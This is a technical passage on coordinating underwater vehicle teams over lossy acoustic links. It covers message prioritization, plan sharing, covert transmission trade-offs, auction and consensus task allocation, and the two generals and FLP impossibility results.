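The first three messages take exactly 170 bits, so vehicle 2 sends them and leaves out the report. In the next cycle, there is a 50% chance that vehicle 3 already has the contact. This halves the value of repeating it to 1.8 per 100 bits, which is still more than the value of a new set of waypoints. The report to the supervisor has no value in any cycle, so it is sent only if a packet has space left over.

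The ranking is only as accurate as the estimated gains, which are hard to calculate. The value of a contact depends on what vehicle 3 would otherwise do, which depends on packets that vehicle 2 may have missed. A simpler approach is to keep repeating the same information. According to *Adaptable Underwater Networks*, the commercial Neptune software transmits a summary of each vehicle's picture until all the copies agree, which is robust but uses a lot of capacity.

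The formula allows the supervisor to be a receiver, so the zero in the table comes from a choice about whose decisions to count. The same paper describes work by Basagni and colleagues (2014) on submarine surveillance, in which a vehicle collects data from sensors and plans its path to deliver as much value as possible before the data goes out of date. In that work, the value counts only when the data reaches its collection point.

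### Sending plans

A position report describes the past, and a plan covers the period in which the next few packets may be lost. In plan sharing, each vehicle

1. plans its route around the latest plans it has received from teammates,
2. broadcasts the new plan in a compact form, and
3. keeps to it within an agreed tolerance until it has broadcast another.

The two waypoints in the table take 65 bits and can cover up to 511 seconds, or about 770 metres of travel. A teammate that receives this plan can avoid the sender for eight minutes even if it receives no other message. Tiranti and colleagues simulated vehicles that rely on old plans in this way.

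*Improving Robustness and Deployability in Distributed MPC Formation Control* (2024) covers vehicles that hold a formation by exchanging predicted paths as smooth curves. Designers of such methods often assume double-precision numbers, which can express a distance of one kilometre to the nearest picometre. The paper proposes working out a typical path and sending only a rounded description of how the actual path differs from it. This method was chosen because it performed best in numerical tests.

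Teammates may go on relying on a plan after the vehicle has abandoned it. If vehicle 2 turns aside for a contact, its old plan is worse than none, so a vehicle should send a message as soon as its plan changes. Plans are also unusually useful to the supervisor because they can arrive before the vehicle acts. The relay has a 97% chance of receiving at least one of five broadcasts over 250 seconds. If the vehicle repeats a 500-second plan that often, the supervisor will usually have some time to object, though the objection also has to reach the vehicle.

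### Learning where packets arrive

The example assumes that every packet has an even chance of arriving. In practice, the chance depends on where the sender and receiver are, and a vehicle that could predict it might hold a message until it is more likely to arrive. If vehicle 3 has a 20% chance of receiving the contact now and an 80% chance two cycles later, waiting raises the expected gain from 0.6 to 2.4 minutes, less any loss caused by the delay.

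*Decentralized Gaussian Process Classification and an Application in Subsea Robotics* (Gao, He and colleagues at Virginia Tech and the US Naval Research Laboratory, 2025) presents a way for vehicles to learn such a map together. Because the vehicles transmit in fixed time slots, a receiver can tell when a packet is missing. It records each success or failure, along with the horizontal positions of both vehicles. The sender doesn't learn the outcome unless the receiver reports it, so the vehicles need to share some of their records.

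Packets usually have to carry other mission data as well, so the researchers allowed only one or two shared points in each. The software chooses the points that best represent all the others nearby, by minimizing

tr(K_NN − K_Nm K_mm⁻¹ K_mN)

K contains the similarity between each pair of records, from 0 to 1, based on how close their positions are. N denotes all the local records, and m denotes the records to share. The result is the uncertainty that remains after a receiver gets the shared records. Suppose records A and B have a similarity of 0.8, and record C has a similarity of 0.1 to both. Sharing A leaves an uncertainty of 3 − (1 + 0.8² + 0.1²) = 1.35, while sharing C leaves 1.98, so A is the better choice. The vehicle sends A's position and an estimate of how well communication works near it, based on all three records.

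Gao and colleagues tested this on data from earlier field trials with two or three vehicles. Between 38% and 51% of packets had arrived in those trials, close to the rate in the example team. They compared three ways of choosing which two points to share, scoring each by how often the resulting map correctly predicted success or failure.

| Data | Packets received | Best points by the rule | Random points | Worst points by the rule |
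|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts Bay, two vehicles | 425 of 892 | 69.4% | 65.0% | 56.2% |
| Claytor Lake, two vehicles | 424 of 1,126 | 74.4% | 74.9% | 74.4% |
| Massachusetts Bay, three vehicles | 358 of 698 | 72.7% | 69.7% | 69.8% |

The rule helped in the bay but not in the lake, where random points did slightly better. However, the rule gave more reliable probabilities for the lake, scoring 0.49 against 0.53 for random points on a measure that penalizes confident mistakes (lower is better).

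The packets and losses were real, but the researchers ran the sharing afterwards on a computer. They also tuned one model setting on all the data beforehand and left out depth, echoes and currents. No vehicle has yet used the map to decide when to send or where to go, so its benefit to a team is unknown.

Vehicles can also move to improve a link, which requires the communication software to send requests to the planning software. *Adaptable Underwater Networks* reports a trial of this arrangement in Loch Ness in January 2019. Two small vehicles stayed on the surface within circles of 70 metres' radius and served as reference points for a third, which travelled twice around a square at a depth of 5 metres. The software put ranging data into spare space in other messages, so it needed no separate packets. When the third vehicle surfaced, its estimated position was off by about 7 metres, compared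 with about 87 metres when the position was recalculated without the acoustic ranges.

This single run tested only part of what the design allows. The communication software could request that the surface vehicles return to their positions, but people had fixed those positions in advance. The researchers left requests that change during a mission, such as following the submerged vehicle, for later work.

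### Learned rules and the risk of detection

On a covert mission, each transmission can also reveal the team to an opponent. In *Task-Oriented Sensing and Covert Transmissions for Collaborative Multi-AUV Systems*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained simulated vehicles to weigh this risk against the value of a message. Four vehicles hunted a moving target in a volume of 1,000 by 1,000 by 200 metres while an eavesdropper listened. Each vehicle measured only the direction to the target. At each time step, it decided whether to transmit and how loudly, then where to move.

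The training reward for communication combined a message's benefit to the hunt with penalties for sending it and for being heard. The vehicles learned to transmit more when they were unsure of the target's position and less once they had located it. Their efficiency, defined as the capture rate divided by the number of steps, was about 20% higher than with IC3Net, an earlier method that learns when to send but uses a fixed power. Sending in every step also did worse, because packets collided.

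An earlier simulation by the same group measured the price of staying hidden. In *Joint Optimization of Cooperation Efficiency and Communication Covertness for Target Detection* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a central vehicle assigns search tasks to up to eight others. The covertness limit, ε, requires the eavesdropper's false-alarm rate and miss rate to add up to at least 1 − ε. A listener that guesses at random has a total of 1, so a small ε means that listening hardly helps. The software enforces this through a stricter condition,

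½ [ln(1 + γ) − γ/(1 + γ)] ≤ 2ε²

where γ is the strength of the team's signal at the eavesdropper relative to the noise. For small values, γ can be at most about 2.8ε, so the permitted power falls roughly in proportion to ε. Tightening the limit from 0.05 to 0.02 cuts it by about 60%. In the simulation, this reduced the team's efficiency by 55%, from 0.0075 to 0.0034. Orders from the central vehicle and status reports from the others became unreliable, and some tasks failed.

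A designer can learn little about a real team from the position of this drop, because the simulation assumes a bandwidth of 10 MHz around a 30 kHz carrier, while real acoustic modems have a few kilohertz. The published formula for travel time also divides the speed of sound by the distance, instead of the distance by the speed. The general trade-off doesn't depend on these details, since a quieter signal is also harder for teammates to receive. Xu and colleagues consider policies trained only in simulation to be weakly tied to real conditions, unless the training accounts for uncertainty, the vehicle's physical limits or the conditions of deployment.

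### Reserving capacity for the supervisor

Neither of these simulations includes a supervisor. Their rewards count targets found, time, energy and exposure, so when a vehicle sends a report to help a person understand the mission, it only lowers its reward. In the example team, the relay can overhear messages between vehicles, so the supervisor at least sees their contacts and plans. If a vehicle learns to transmit just loudly enough to reach a nearby teammate, the supervisor loses that information too.

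The most direct remedy is to reserve part of the channel before the mission. The table compares three ways to do this for the 51-bit report in the earlier example.

| Reserved capacity | Cost to the team | Average time between reports from one vehicle at the relay |
|---|---|---|
| 51 bits in every packet | 20% of each packet | 100 s |
| 51 bits in every fifth packet | 4% of capacity | 500 s |
| A sixth time slot, which the vehicles use in turn for a full packet | average gap between packets from a teammate grows from 100 to 120 s | 480 s |

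With the first option, vehicle 2 would have to leave out its waypoints and lose 1 of the 4.5 minutes that its packet was expected to save. The second option uses much less of the link's capacity, but a vehicle can travel 750 metres between reports.

Designers can instead give the report a value that grows until the relay acknowledges a report. If the value grows by 0.1 minutes per cycle, the report overtakes the waypoints after eight cycles, or just under seven minutes. But if four new contacts fill every packet, the report waits 19 cycles, or about 16 minutes. The supervisor then waits longest when the team has the most to report, so there is good reason to add a fixed maximum wait.

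Some learned methods already guarantee each sender a minimum. Gou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Fair-Effective Communications and Robustness in Underwater Acoustic Sensor Networks*, trained simulated sensor nodes to balance their own requirements against the performance of the whole network, because unfair allocation can starve some links. They did not consider supervisors, but a designer could guarantee a similar minimum for the link to the relay.

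Reserved bits are of little use if the relay is on a bad link. Schneider and Schmidt had robotic kayaks follow an underwater vehicle at a short distance and forward its messages to the ship over Wi-Fi. This gave the sound a shorter, steeper path, which reduced the bending and echoes that destroy packets. However, this requires an extra boat that has to stay near the vehicle and shows roughly where the vehicle is.

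On a covert mission, the reserved reports add to the risk of detection. A vehicle with a reliable map of where the relay can receive low-power transmissions could hold its reports until it reaches one of those places. Before the dive, the supervisor would have to agree to the longer silence, because the vehicle could not request it later without transmitting.

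## How vehicles divide tasks when messages are lost

In a mine hunt, a contact is useful only if a vehicle goes back to inspect it. The team must decide which vehicle inspects each contact and which vehicles keep searching.

An article on MarineLink describes a vehicle team built by CMRE, NATO's research centre in La Spezia. One vehicle, MUSCLE, searches large areas with a synthetic aperture sonar, which combines many pings into one sharp image. Its software compares these images with a library of objects and estimates how certain each match is. A second vehicle, Black CAT, returns to inspect the contacts up close with a camera and short-range sonars. The vehicles run shared software, the Distributed and Decoupled Collaborative Autonomy Framework (D2CAF), and exchange messages in JANUS, NATO's standard format for acoustic modems. A surface relay passes messages between vehicles that are out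 of contact and reports detections to the ship.

CMRE has taken these systems to Greek, Spanish and Italian mine-hunting exercises. A photograph in Marine Technology Reporter (2019) shows both vehicles aboard the research ship Alliance before the 2017 Greek exercise. Neither article reports how many contacts Black CAT found again or how many messages arrived.

According to CMRE's programme manager, MUSCLE decides what the group should do next, even though the software's name includes the word "distributed". It maps the risk that it has missed something, then either searches again or sends another vehicle. This is close to leader-based coordination, and the two vehicles' sensors largely fix their roles in advance. A team with several vehicles that could inspect the same contact needs a rule for choosing between them.

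### An auction over an acoustic link

Suppose vehicle 1 of the example team finds a contact and acts as auctioneer.

1. Vehicle 1 broadcasts the contact's position.
2. Each teammate calculates a bid, for instance from its travel time to the contact, and broadcasts it in its own time slot.
3. In the next cycle, vehicle 1 awards the contact to the best bidder.
4. The winner acknowledges the award.

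Without losses, this takes less than 100 seconds. But a teammate can only take part if it receives the announcement and vehicle 1 receives its bid, which happens one time in four. The chance that vehicle 1 receives no bids is (3/4)³, or about 42%.

The award can also get lost. Without acknowledgements, the winner has a 50% chance of never learning of its task, in which case nobody inspects the contact. *Auctions for multi-robot task allocation in communication limited environments* (Otte, Kuhlman and Sofge, 2020) studies auctions in which the auctioneer does the task itself if no acknowledgement arrives. On the example team, the award and the acknowledgement both arrive in a quarter of cases, and only the winner goes. In half, the award is lost and the auctioneer, vehicle 1, goes. In the remaining quarter, only the acknowledgement is lost and both vehicles go. The team therefore duplicates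 some tasks instead of dropping them. This is usually a good trade in a mine hunt, because a second inspection wastes time but a missed one may leave a mine.

A parallel auction offers all tasks at once, while a sequential auction offers one per round so each bid can take account of the tasks the bidder has already won. For ten contacts, the example team would need two cycles for the parallel auction and eleven cycles, or about nine minutes, for the sequential one. A combinatorial auction accepts bids on whole groups of tasks.

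Otte and colleagues compared six types of auction, in simulation and on small quadrotor aircraft, with communication ranging from perfect to nonexistent. Many performed similarly over perfect links but got worse in different ways as messages were lost. G-Prim, which adapts an older method for dividing up routes, did relatively well over poor links, as did a version that repeats it. Announcing earlier winners again in later rounds was an easy way to improve auctions with several rounds.

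All of these auctions need an auctioneer. In Munafo's (2017) *A market-based task allocation framework for autonomous underwater surveillance networks*, any vehicle can take that role when it intends to carry out a task. The vehicles periodically hold new auctions to recover from lost messages and respond to changes. Munafo tested the framework in simulations of an anti-submarine mission.

### The consensus-based bundle algorithm

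Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, removed the auctioneer. In their consensus-based bundle algorithm, each vehicle keeps an ordered list of the tasks it intends to do, called its bundle, and a table showing the highest bid it knows of for each task and the vehicle that made it.

To build its bundle, vehicle i calculates how much each remaining task j would add to its total score if it fitted the task into its route at the best point:

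cᵢⱼ = maxₙ S(p ⊕ₙ j) − S(p)

Here p is the current route, S is its score, and ⊕ₙ inserts the task at position n. The vehicle considers only tasks whose gain exceeds the highest bid in its table. It adds the task with the largest gain, records that gain as its bid, and repeats until the list is full or it can't win any more tasks.

The vehicles then exchange their tables. A vehicle that has been outbid on a task gives up that task and every task it added afterwards, because it calculated those later bids assuming it would also do the lost one. It then fills the gaps with new bids.

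Choi and colleagues proved that this process ends with each task on at most one vehicle's list. If the vehicles exchange messages in synchronized rounds over a connected network, the process takes at most as many rounds as the number of tasks to be assigned multiplied by the number of hops between the two most distant vehicles. The total score is at least half of the best possible score.

The proof requires that taking on one task never makes another more valuable to a vehicle. Mine hunting can easily break this condition. Suppose each contact is worth 30 points minus one point per minute of extra travel, and two contacts are 20 minutes from the vehicle and one minute from each other. Either contact alone is worth 10 points, but once the vehicle has one on its list, the other is worth 29. Designers therefore have to take the condition into account when they choose how to score tasks.

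The guarantee of half the best score also depends on accurate bids. Vehicles with different information about the situation can still reach an assignment without conflicts, but a vehicle whose position estimate is 500 metres off may win a contact that a teammate could reach sooner.

Lost packets make the bound on the number of rounds much less useful. With ten contacts and all vehicles in range of each other, the algorithm needs at most ten rounds. In the example team, it takes about five cycles on average for every vehicle to receive at least one packet from each of the other three. Ten such rounds would take about 42 minutes even if each vehicle's table fitted into one packet, but a table of ten contacts needs three. Each entry takes about 36 bits for the contact's number, the bidder, the bid and the time, so only four entries fit in a packet beside the vehicle's status.

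### One contact with two vehicles, another with none

To save space, vehicles can send only the entries that have changed. A single lost packet can then have lasting effects.

Suppose vehicles 3 and 4 both carry cameras, and contacts A and B lie on the straight line between them. Each contact is worth 60 points minus one for every minute until a vehicle reaches it.

| | Travel time to A | Bid for A | Travel time to B | Bid for B |
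|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 3 | 5 min | 55 | 15 min, past A | 45 |
| Vehicle 4 | 17 min, past B | 43 | 7 min | 53 |

Each vehicle first puts both contacts on its list. If their packets arrive, vehicle 3 removes B from its list, vehicle 4 removes A, and each inspects the nearer contact.

If vehicle 3 misses the packet with vehicle 4's bids, it inspects A after five minutes and continues to B, where it arrives eight minutes after vehicle 4. It wastes ten minutes and 900 metres of travel because of the lost packet. If vehicle 4 had repeated its bids in every cycle, vehicle 3 would have had about a 1 in 64 chance of missing every copy before leaving A.

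In another run, the bids arrive and vehicle 3 gives up B. Vehicle 4 then detects that its battery is too low, removes B from its list and broadcasts the change once. Vehicle 3 misses that packet. Its table still lists vehicle 4 as the winner with 53 points, more than the 45 it could bid, so it does not bid again. No vehicle inspects B, although neither table shows a conflict. If the relay received the packet, the supervisor knows that B is free and can order vehicle 3 to inspect it. Otherwise the contact may stay uninspected until the vehicles surface, and software that treats it as inspected by vehicle 4 could mark the area as clear.

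Asynchronous versions of the algorithm do not need synchronized rounds. Johnson, Ponda and colleagues developed them further for real-time use in *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments* (2011). The asynchronous versions add rules for when a vehicle should repeat a bid. For example, if vehicle 4 receives vehicle 3's lower bid for B, it can send its own again. This only helps if both packets arrive, and it does not help with a contact that vehicle 4 has already given up.

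A time limit on claims can recover the dropped contact. If vehicle 4 has to renew its claim in every cycle, vehicle 3 can treat B as free after ten cycles of silence, or just over eight minutes. With half of all packets lost, a valid claim would lapse by mistake about once in a thousand times. On a link as bad as the one at 960 metres off La Spezia, where 9% of packets arrived, it would lapse 39% of the time, and the vehicles would duplicate inspections. No time limit prevents both dropped contacts and duplicate inspections on every link.

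### Results at different loss rates

The most detailed recent comparison is a simulation in Lott and Honary's *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026). In one part, four stationary robots had to divide ten known targets before setting off. An allocation counted as complete if every target was on exactly one robot's route, and as stable if it then stayed the same for a set number of rounds. Each trial ran for at most 500 rounds.

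| Method | Complete, no losses | Stable, no losses | Complete, 50% lost | Stable, 50% lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous bundle algorithm | 100 | 98 | 35 | 9 |
| Performance impact (bids by effect on route length) | 97 | 70 | 18 | 3 |
| Genetic algorithm (robots exchange and improve whole plans) | 100 | 100 | 5 | 4 |
| Hybrid method (each robot also predicts teammates' plans) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
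| Matching method (each robot calculates the whole assignment) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In 100 trials at the example team's loss rate, the bundle algorithm usually failed to produce a complete allocation, even with up to 500 rounds. The team would need almost seven hours to run that many rounds.

The perfect scores of the last two methods may not carry over to underwater vehicles. All robots started with the same list of targets and starting positions. In the matching method, each robot ran the same calculation on this data and got the same answer, so it sent no messages that could be lost. Underwater vehicles find contacts during the mission and have different estimates of the team's positions, so two vehicles running the same calculation can still choose the same contact.

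The differences were much smaller once the robots moved. Each robot kept replanning during the mission, which ended when the team had visited every target. Averaged over 24 conditions with up to 70% message loss, the longest route in the team was 26.9 steps with the bundle algorithm and 24.5 with the best method. A robot that did not know about a teammate's visit could visit the target again, and even the best method averaged about 1.4 such repeat visits per mission. Failure to agree in advance mostly led to extra travel rather than missed targets, because a target stayed on the robots' lists until they had evidence that someone had reached it.

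An underwater team can use the same rule, but each error would do more harm. Messages in the simulation took 0.04 seconds to arrive and a robot took about 1.6 seconds to move one step, so it could often correct its plan before going far. A vehicle in the example team, by contrast, travels 75 metres between its own broadcasts. The simulation also never dropped the messages that prevented collisions.

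Message loss does the most harm when vehicles plan many tasks ahead. In Lott and Honary (2026), *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications*, when every message arrived, robots using the bundle algorithm travelled the least in total if they could plan up to twelve tasks ahead. When a quarter of messages were lost, the best limit was two. Keeping the limit at twelve increased total travel by 14% and the longest route by 30%, probably because more outdated claims stayed unresolved. However, shorter lists give the supervisor much less warning of where a vehicle is going, since it can report only its next two tasks instead of its next twelve.

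### What has been tried underwater

Thota, Paine and Bizyaeva (2026), in *Tunable Spatial Task Allocation with Application to Maritime Swarms*, simulated a survey of tuna crabs on the seabed in which ten underwater vehicles divided ten sites without bids. Each vehicle keeps a number for its preference for each site and broadcasts these numbers without expecting an acknowledgement. The preferences change according to

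τ dZᵢ/dt = −d Zᵢ + u S(α Zᵢ + γ Σ Zₖ + bᵢ)

Zᵢ is the vehicle's list of preferences, and Zₖ are the lists it has received from teammates. The term bᵢ lowers the preference for distant sites, α strengthens preferences the vehicle already has, and S favours the site with the highest total. The constants τ, d and u set how quickly and strongly the preferences change. Vehicles tend to gather at the same site if γ is positive, and they spread out if it is negative enough.

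The vehicles could communicate within 3.5 km, and all ten reached different sites. The assignments differed from the optimum by between 4.5% and 16%. A lost packet leaves a vehicle with outdated information about one teammate's preferences, which is less abrupt than a lost award. However, a vehicle steers towards a weighted average of the sites, so while undecided it may head for a point between two of them. The method also produces no award for a supervisor to read or approve. Thota and colleagues have not yet tested it on physical vehicles.

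*Dynamic Median Consensus for Marine Multi-Robot Systems Using Acoustic Communication* (2022) tests a simpler kind of agreement on real modems, in what it describes as the first experimental use of a consensus protocol in an underwater team. The robots took turns transmitting and worked towards the median of their measurements, which a single bad reading hardly affects. This result doesn't transfer easily to dividing tasks, because an error in a median can shrink gradually as more packets arrive, whereas a contact is either on a vehicle's list or not. The evidence for using auctions and bundles at sea therefore still comes mainly from simulations, most of them with far faster links.

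### Coordination without messages

Vehicles that can see each other can stay together without a modem. Ramesh and colleagues describe rules modelled on fish schools, in which each robot adjusts its course and spacing to its neighbours. In one of the simplest, a robot only turns left or right, depending on its neighbours' headings.

On 29 August 2026, 116 small vehicles set a Guinness World Record for the most autonomous underwater vehicles operating at once. They held formation by sight for 34 minutes in an outdoor swimming pool at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, according to 马 (2026), *116艘水下自主航行器同时航行创下吉尼斯世界新纪录*, in Shaanxi Daily. Each vehicle was about 60 centimetres long, weighed 5 kilograms and used smartphone hardware for its camera and computing. The vehicles followed a preset route of more than 500 metres without human control or wireless communication, according to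 冯 (2026), *西北工业大学116艘水下自主航行器实现同步编队航行 创吉尼斯世界纪录*, in China Education News. Their average speed was therefore about 0.25 m/s.

The record shows that cheap vehicles can keep a large formation in a pool using only cameras. It is not evidence about acoustic coordination at sea, because the vehicles exchanged no acoustic messages and had no tasks to divide. A pool has no tides, and its water is usually much clearer than a harbour's. In the mine search described earlier, neighbouring lanes are 90 metres apart, which is too far for most underwater cameras. Even a vehicle that can see its neighbour cannot tell from the neighbour's movements which contacts the neighbour has already inspected.

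For a search, the simplest way to avoid messages is to divide the area before the dive and have each vehicle inspect every contact in its own part. Two vehicles then never choose the same contact if their positions are accurate, but the work can be uneven. If eight of ten contacts are in one vehicle's area and each inspection takes ten minutes, that vehicle needs 80 minutes for inspections alone. Four vehicles sharing all ten contacts could finish in about 30 minutes, plus travel. If a vehicle fails, its area also stays unsearched unless the plan assigns a teammate to take over by default.

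Bapat, Bora and colleagues (2022) developed two task allocation algorithms for teams with almost no communication (*Distributed Task Allocation Algorithms for Multi-Agent Systems With Very Low Communication*). The algorithms might be useful in stealth missions or during jamming, for example, according to the University of Maryland's *New algorithms for multi-robot systems in low communication situations*.

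Vehicles can also work separately and meet at agreed times. *Results from the Robocademy ITN* (2019) describes such a scheme for mine hunting, based on trial data and experiments with vehicle-control software. Three vehicles search separate areas and then gather to exchange what they have found. In one example, they send one vehicle back to the known targets and divide the remaining search area between the other two. The time needed to revisit the targets determines when they meet again, and the two searching vehicles adjust their paths to fit that time.

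A vehicle 2 km from the meeting point needs 22 minutes to get there at 1.5 m/s and another 22 to return. But once the vehicles meet, they can negotiate at short range, where more packets usually arrive, and repeat messages until they all have the same task list. If they meet beside the relay, the supervisor can receive that list and the time of the next meeting before the vehicles separate.

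## What a team can and cannot agree on over a lossy link

When vehicles are kilometres apart instead of meeting beside the relay, the last packet of any exchange may fail to arrive, and its sender cannot tell whether it did. In a search, this usually leads only to some extra travel. But some actions are useful only if several vehicles take them together. Suppose vehicles 1 and 2 want to close in on a submarine from opposite sides. If only one of them goes, the submarine escapes on the other side, and the vehicle has left its search lane empty for nothing.

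### The two generals problem

Computer scientists illustrate this situation with two divisions of an army camped on hills on either side of an enemy. The divisions win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. Their generals can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger. Jim Gray formalized the problem in 1978, and Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026), in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, call it the first distributed computing problem proved unsolvable.

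Vehicle 1 might broadcast "go at 14:00", but vehicle 1 should not go unless vehicle 2 has received the message, so vehicle 2 sends an acknowledgement. Vehicle 1 will stay in its lane if the acknowledgement does not arrive, so vehicle 2 needs an acknowledgement of its acknowledgement, and so on.

Exchanging more packets does not solve this. Suppose it did, and take the case in which the vehicles go after the smallest possible number of packets has arrived. The sender of the last packet goes without knowing whether it arrived. Since the two vehicles always go together, the other must go even if that packet is lost. One fewer packet would therefore have been enough, which contradicts the assumption that this was the smallest number. The contradiction is avoided only if the smallest number is zero, but the vehicles had no plan to go before they communicated.

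The proof assumes that any packet may fail and that the vehicles require certainty. It holds even when every packet happens to arrive. Giving up simultaneity doesn't help either, because *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) proved that no exchange can guarantee that if one side attacks, the other will *eventually* attack.

### Why packets cannot create common knowledge

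Halpern and Moses explain the result by what each side knows. In their definition, a vehicle knows a fact if the fact is true in every situation that fits what the vehicle has observed, sent and received. If E φ means that everyone knows φ, then common knowledge of φ is the endless series

C φ = E φ and E E φ and E E E φ and so on

Each packet that arrives adds at most one level of shared knowledge. After the first packet, vehicle 2 knows the plan. After the acknowledgement, vehicle 1 knows that vehicle 2 knows it. To guarantee that they act together, the vehicles need every level, because a vehicle that goes must know that the other is going, that the other knows this too, and so on.

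Halpern and Moses proved that when any packet may fail, a fact can become common knowledge only if it would have done so without any packets arriving. The reasoning resembles the earlier proof. If the last packet that arrived had been lost instead, at least one vehicle couldn't tell the difference, so a fact that was common knowledge would still be common knowledge. The same step can be repeated until no packets arrive.

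Clocks provide a useful exception. If all vehicles have the same time, it becomes common knowledge at 14:00 that it is 14:00. A team that agreed before the dive to surface at 14:00 can then do so without sending anything. Real clocks differ slightly, so the vehicles start to surface within milliseconds of each other, which is close enough.

Vehicles can also use the failure of their link as a signal to coordinate. In an example from Halpern and Moses, two parties each send "OK" in every round as long as they have received every earlier "OK" from the other. After the first missing packet, its intended receiver stops sending, and the other party notices one round later. If both vehicles abandon a joint action when an "OK" is missing, they stop within one round of each other, regardless of which packets are lost. This doesn't contradict the two generals result, because they would also stop if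 no packets arrived. However, the method is useful only with a good link. Two vehicles of the example team would get through a cycle without a loss only one time in four. If 99% of packets arrived, they could continue for an average of 42 minutes.

### When a silent teammate may have stopped

Agreement can fail even if every packet arrives. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) showed this in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* for a link that delivers each message correctly and exactly once, but with no upper limit on the delay. The participants have no synchronized clocks and cannot use timeouts. One of them may stop without warning, and the others cannot tell whether it has stopped or is only slow. Each starts with a vote of 0 or 1, and those still running must settle on the same value by rules that involve no random choices.

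A two-step proof shows that any procedure that never lets two participants decide differently can, in some circumstances, run forever without a decision.

1. *Some starting votes leave the outcome open.* Suppose instead that the starting votes always determined the outcome. Change them one at a time, from a set that leads to 0 to a set that leads to 1. At some point, a single vehicle's vote changes the outcome. But if that vehicle stops before it sends anything, the others see no difference between the two cases and must decide the same way in both.
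2. *The outcome can stay open forever.* For a decision to become fixed, there must be a moment when it depends on a single step by one vehicle, such as whether it receives one message before another. If that vehicle goes silent at this moment, the others have to decide without it, since it may have stopped. They cannot tell which step it took, so that step cannot have fixed the outcome. It is therefore always possible to deliver the messages in an order that leaves the decision open, although each one arrives in the end.

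The result means that every such procedure has a "window of vulnerability", the paper's term for a period in which one silent participant can keep all the others waiting. For example, vehicles 1, 2 and 3 may be ready to abandon a search area when vehicle 4 has not voted. Vehicle 4 may have flooded, or it may be behind a layer of water that bends its signals away.

The theorem does not apply directly to the example team, which has synchronized clocks and fixed time slots, but it shows why the team needs them. Aspnes's *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus* lists the ways researchers had got around the result over the following two decades: random choices, assumptions about timing, failure detectors and stronger synchronization.

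### How unlikely repetition can make a split

Both impossibility results concern guarantees, so a team that accepts a small chance of failure can still coordinate by repeating its messages. Suppose vehicle 1 orders its three teammates to close in at a stated time, and closes in then itself. The table gives the chance that at least one teammate has not received the order by that time. In the last column, each vehicle that receives the order also repeats it, starting in the next cycle.

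| Cycles before the stated time | Time | Only vehicle 1 sends | Every vehicle with the order repeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 s | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 2.5 min | 33% | 7.4% |
| 5 | 4 min | 9.1% | 0.23% |
| 10 | 8 min | 0.29% | 1 in 6 million |

The chance of disagreement falls quickly with more rounds but never reaches zero. Fraigniaud, Patt-Shamir and Rajsbaum (2025) proved in *Coordination Through Stochastic Channels* that when two vehicles lose half their packets, no procedure with fixed rules can push this chance below 0.5ʳ after r rounds, which is about 1 in 1,000 after ten.

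The best rule depends on the loss rate. *Consensus with Stochastic Broadcast* (Fraigniaud, Patt-Shamir and Rajsbaum, 2026) compares two rules for choosing between 0 and 1 after a single round of votes. Under the first, each participant chooses 1 if it knows of any vote for 1. Under the second, called "courteous", each participant follows the majority of the votes it knows, and in a tie it chooses the opposite of its own vote. If the votes that got through have a majority, only a participant whose own vote was lost and went against that majority can see a tie, so switching brings it into agreement with the others.

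With four participants and half of the broadcasts lost, the worst-case chance of disagreement is 37.5% under the courteous rule and 50% under the other. When 90% of broadcasts get through, the chance is 69% under the courteous rule and 10% under the other, so a team that misjudges its link can pick the much worse rule. When half of the broadcasts are lost, a longer procedure reduces the chance of disagreement to about 1 in a million after 20 broadcasts, the lowest possible for that number. These figures assume that each broadcast reaches everyone or no one. The example team's listeners lose packets separately, so the figures do not apply to it exactly.

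### Is a high probability enough?

Engineers often reply to the two generals problem that real systems need only a high probability of success. Halpern and Moses agree that this is achievable under suitable assumptions about message delivery. Requiring only probable success can also save time. *Probable Approximate Coordination* (2023) reports a significant improvement for participants that must respond in a set order over links with random delays.

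The table's weak point is its assumption that losses are independent. If a layer of water cuts one vehicle off for all ten cycles in one mission in 50, the chance of a split is about 2%, more than 100,000 times the table's figure. More repetition within those ten cycles would not reduce it. This case is more realistic than the table because some links in the reservoir and off La Spezia were bad for whole trials.

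Disagreement is much harder to avoid if an opponent chooses which packets fail. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum proved that the chance of disagreement after R rounds is then at least 1/R. No vehicle may act if no packets arrive, and every vehicle must act if all packets arrive. The probability that a given vehicle acts therefore has to rise from 0 to 1 between these cases, and it can be made to do so in R steps, each no larger than the chance of disagreement.

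An earlier algorithm by Varghese and Lynch achieves this limit. One participant picks a random number k from 1 to R and includes it in its messages. Each participant counts how many levels of "everyone knows" it has reached, and acts only if it has received k and its count is at least k. Any two participants' final counts differ by at most one, so the opponent, which cannot see k, can split the group for only one value of k. With ten cycles, the example team would face a 10% risk of a split. Reducing the risk to 0.1% would take 1,000 cycles, or almost 14 hours.

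Natural losses don't follow an opponent's plan, so a real team's risk should usually lie between these two extremes. The acceptable risk depends on how much harm a split would do. At 0.23% per decision, a fleet that makes 1,000 joint decisions should expect about two splits. The engineers' reply is right if each split wastes half an hour of searching, but not if a single split could sink a vehicle or start an attack that half the team has called off. When the harm could be that serious, it is safer to design the task so that one vehicle can do it alone, or so that the vehicles do nothing when packets fail.

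### Timeouts, defaults and majorities

A timeout prevents a silent vehicle from holding up the others forever. For example, vehicles 1, 2 and 3 might stop waiting for vehicle 4's vote after ten cycles. This restores progress only if a working vehicle's vote can be expected to arrive within that time. As with the time limit on claims to a contact, ten cycles would rarely exclude a working vehicle at the example team's loss rate, but would often do so on the worst link off La Spezia. The team can also agree on a default before the dive, such as continuing to search if it has made no decision by 14:00.

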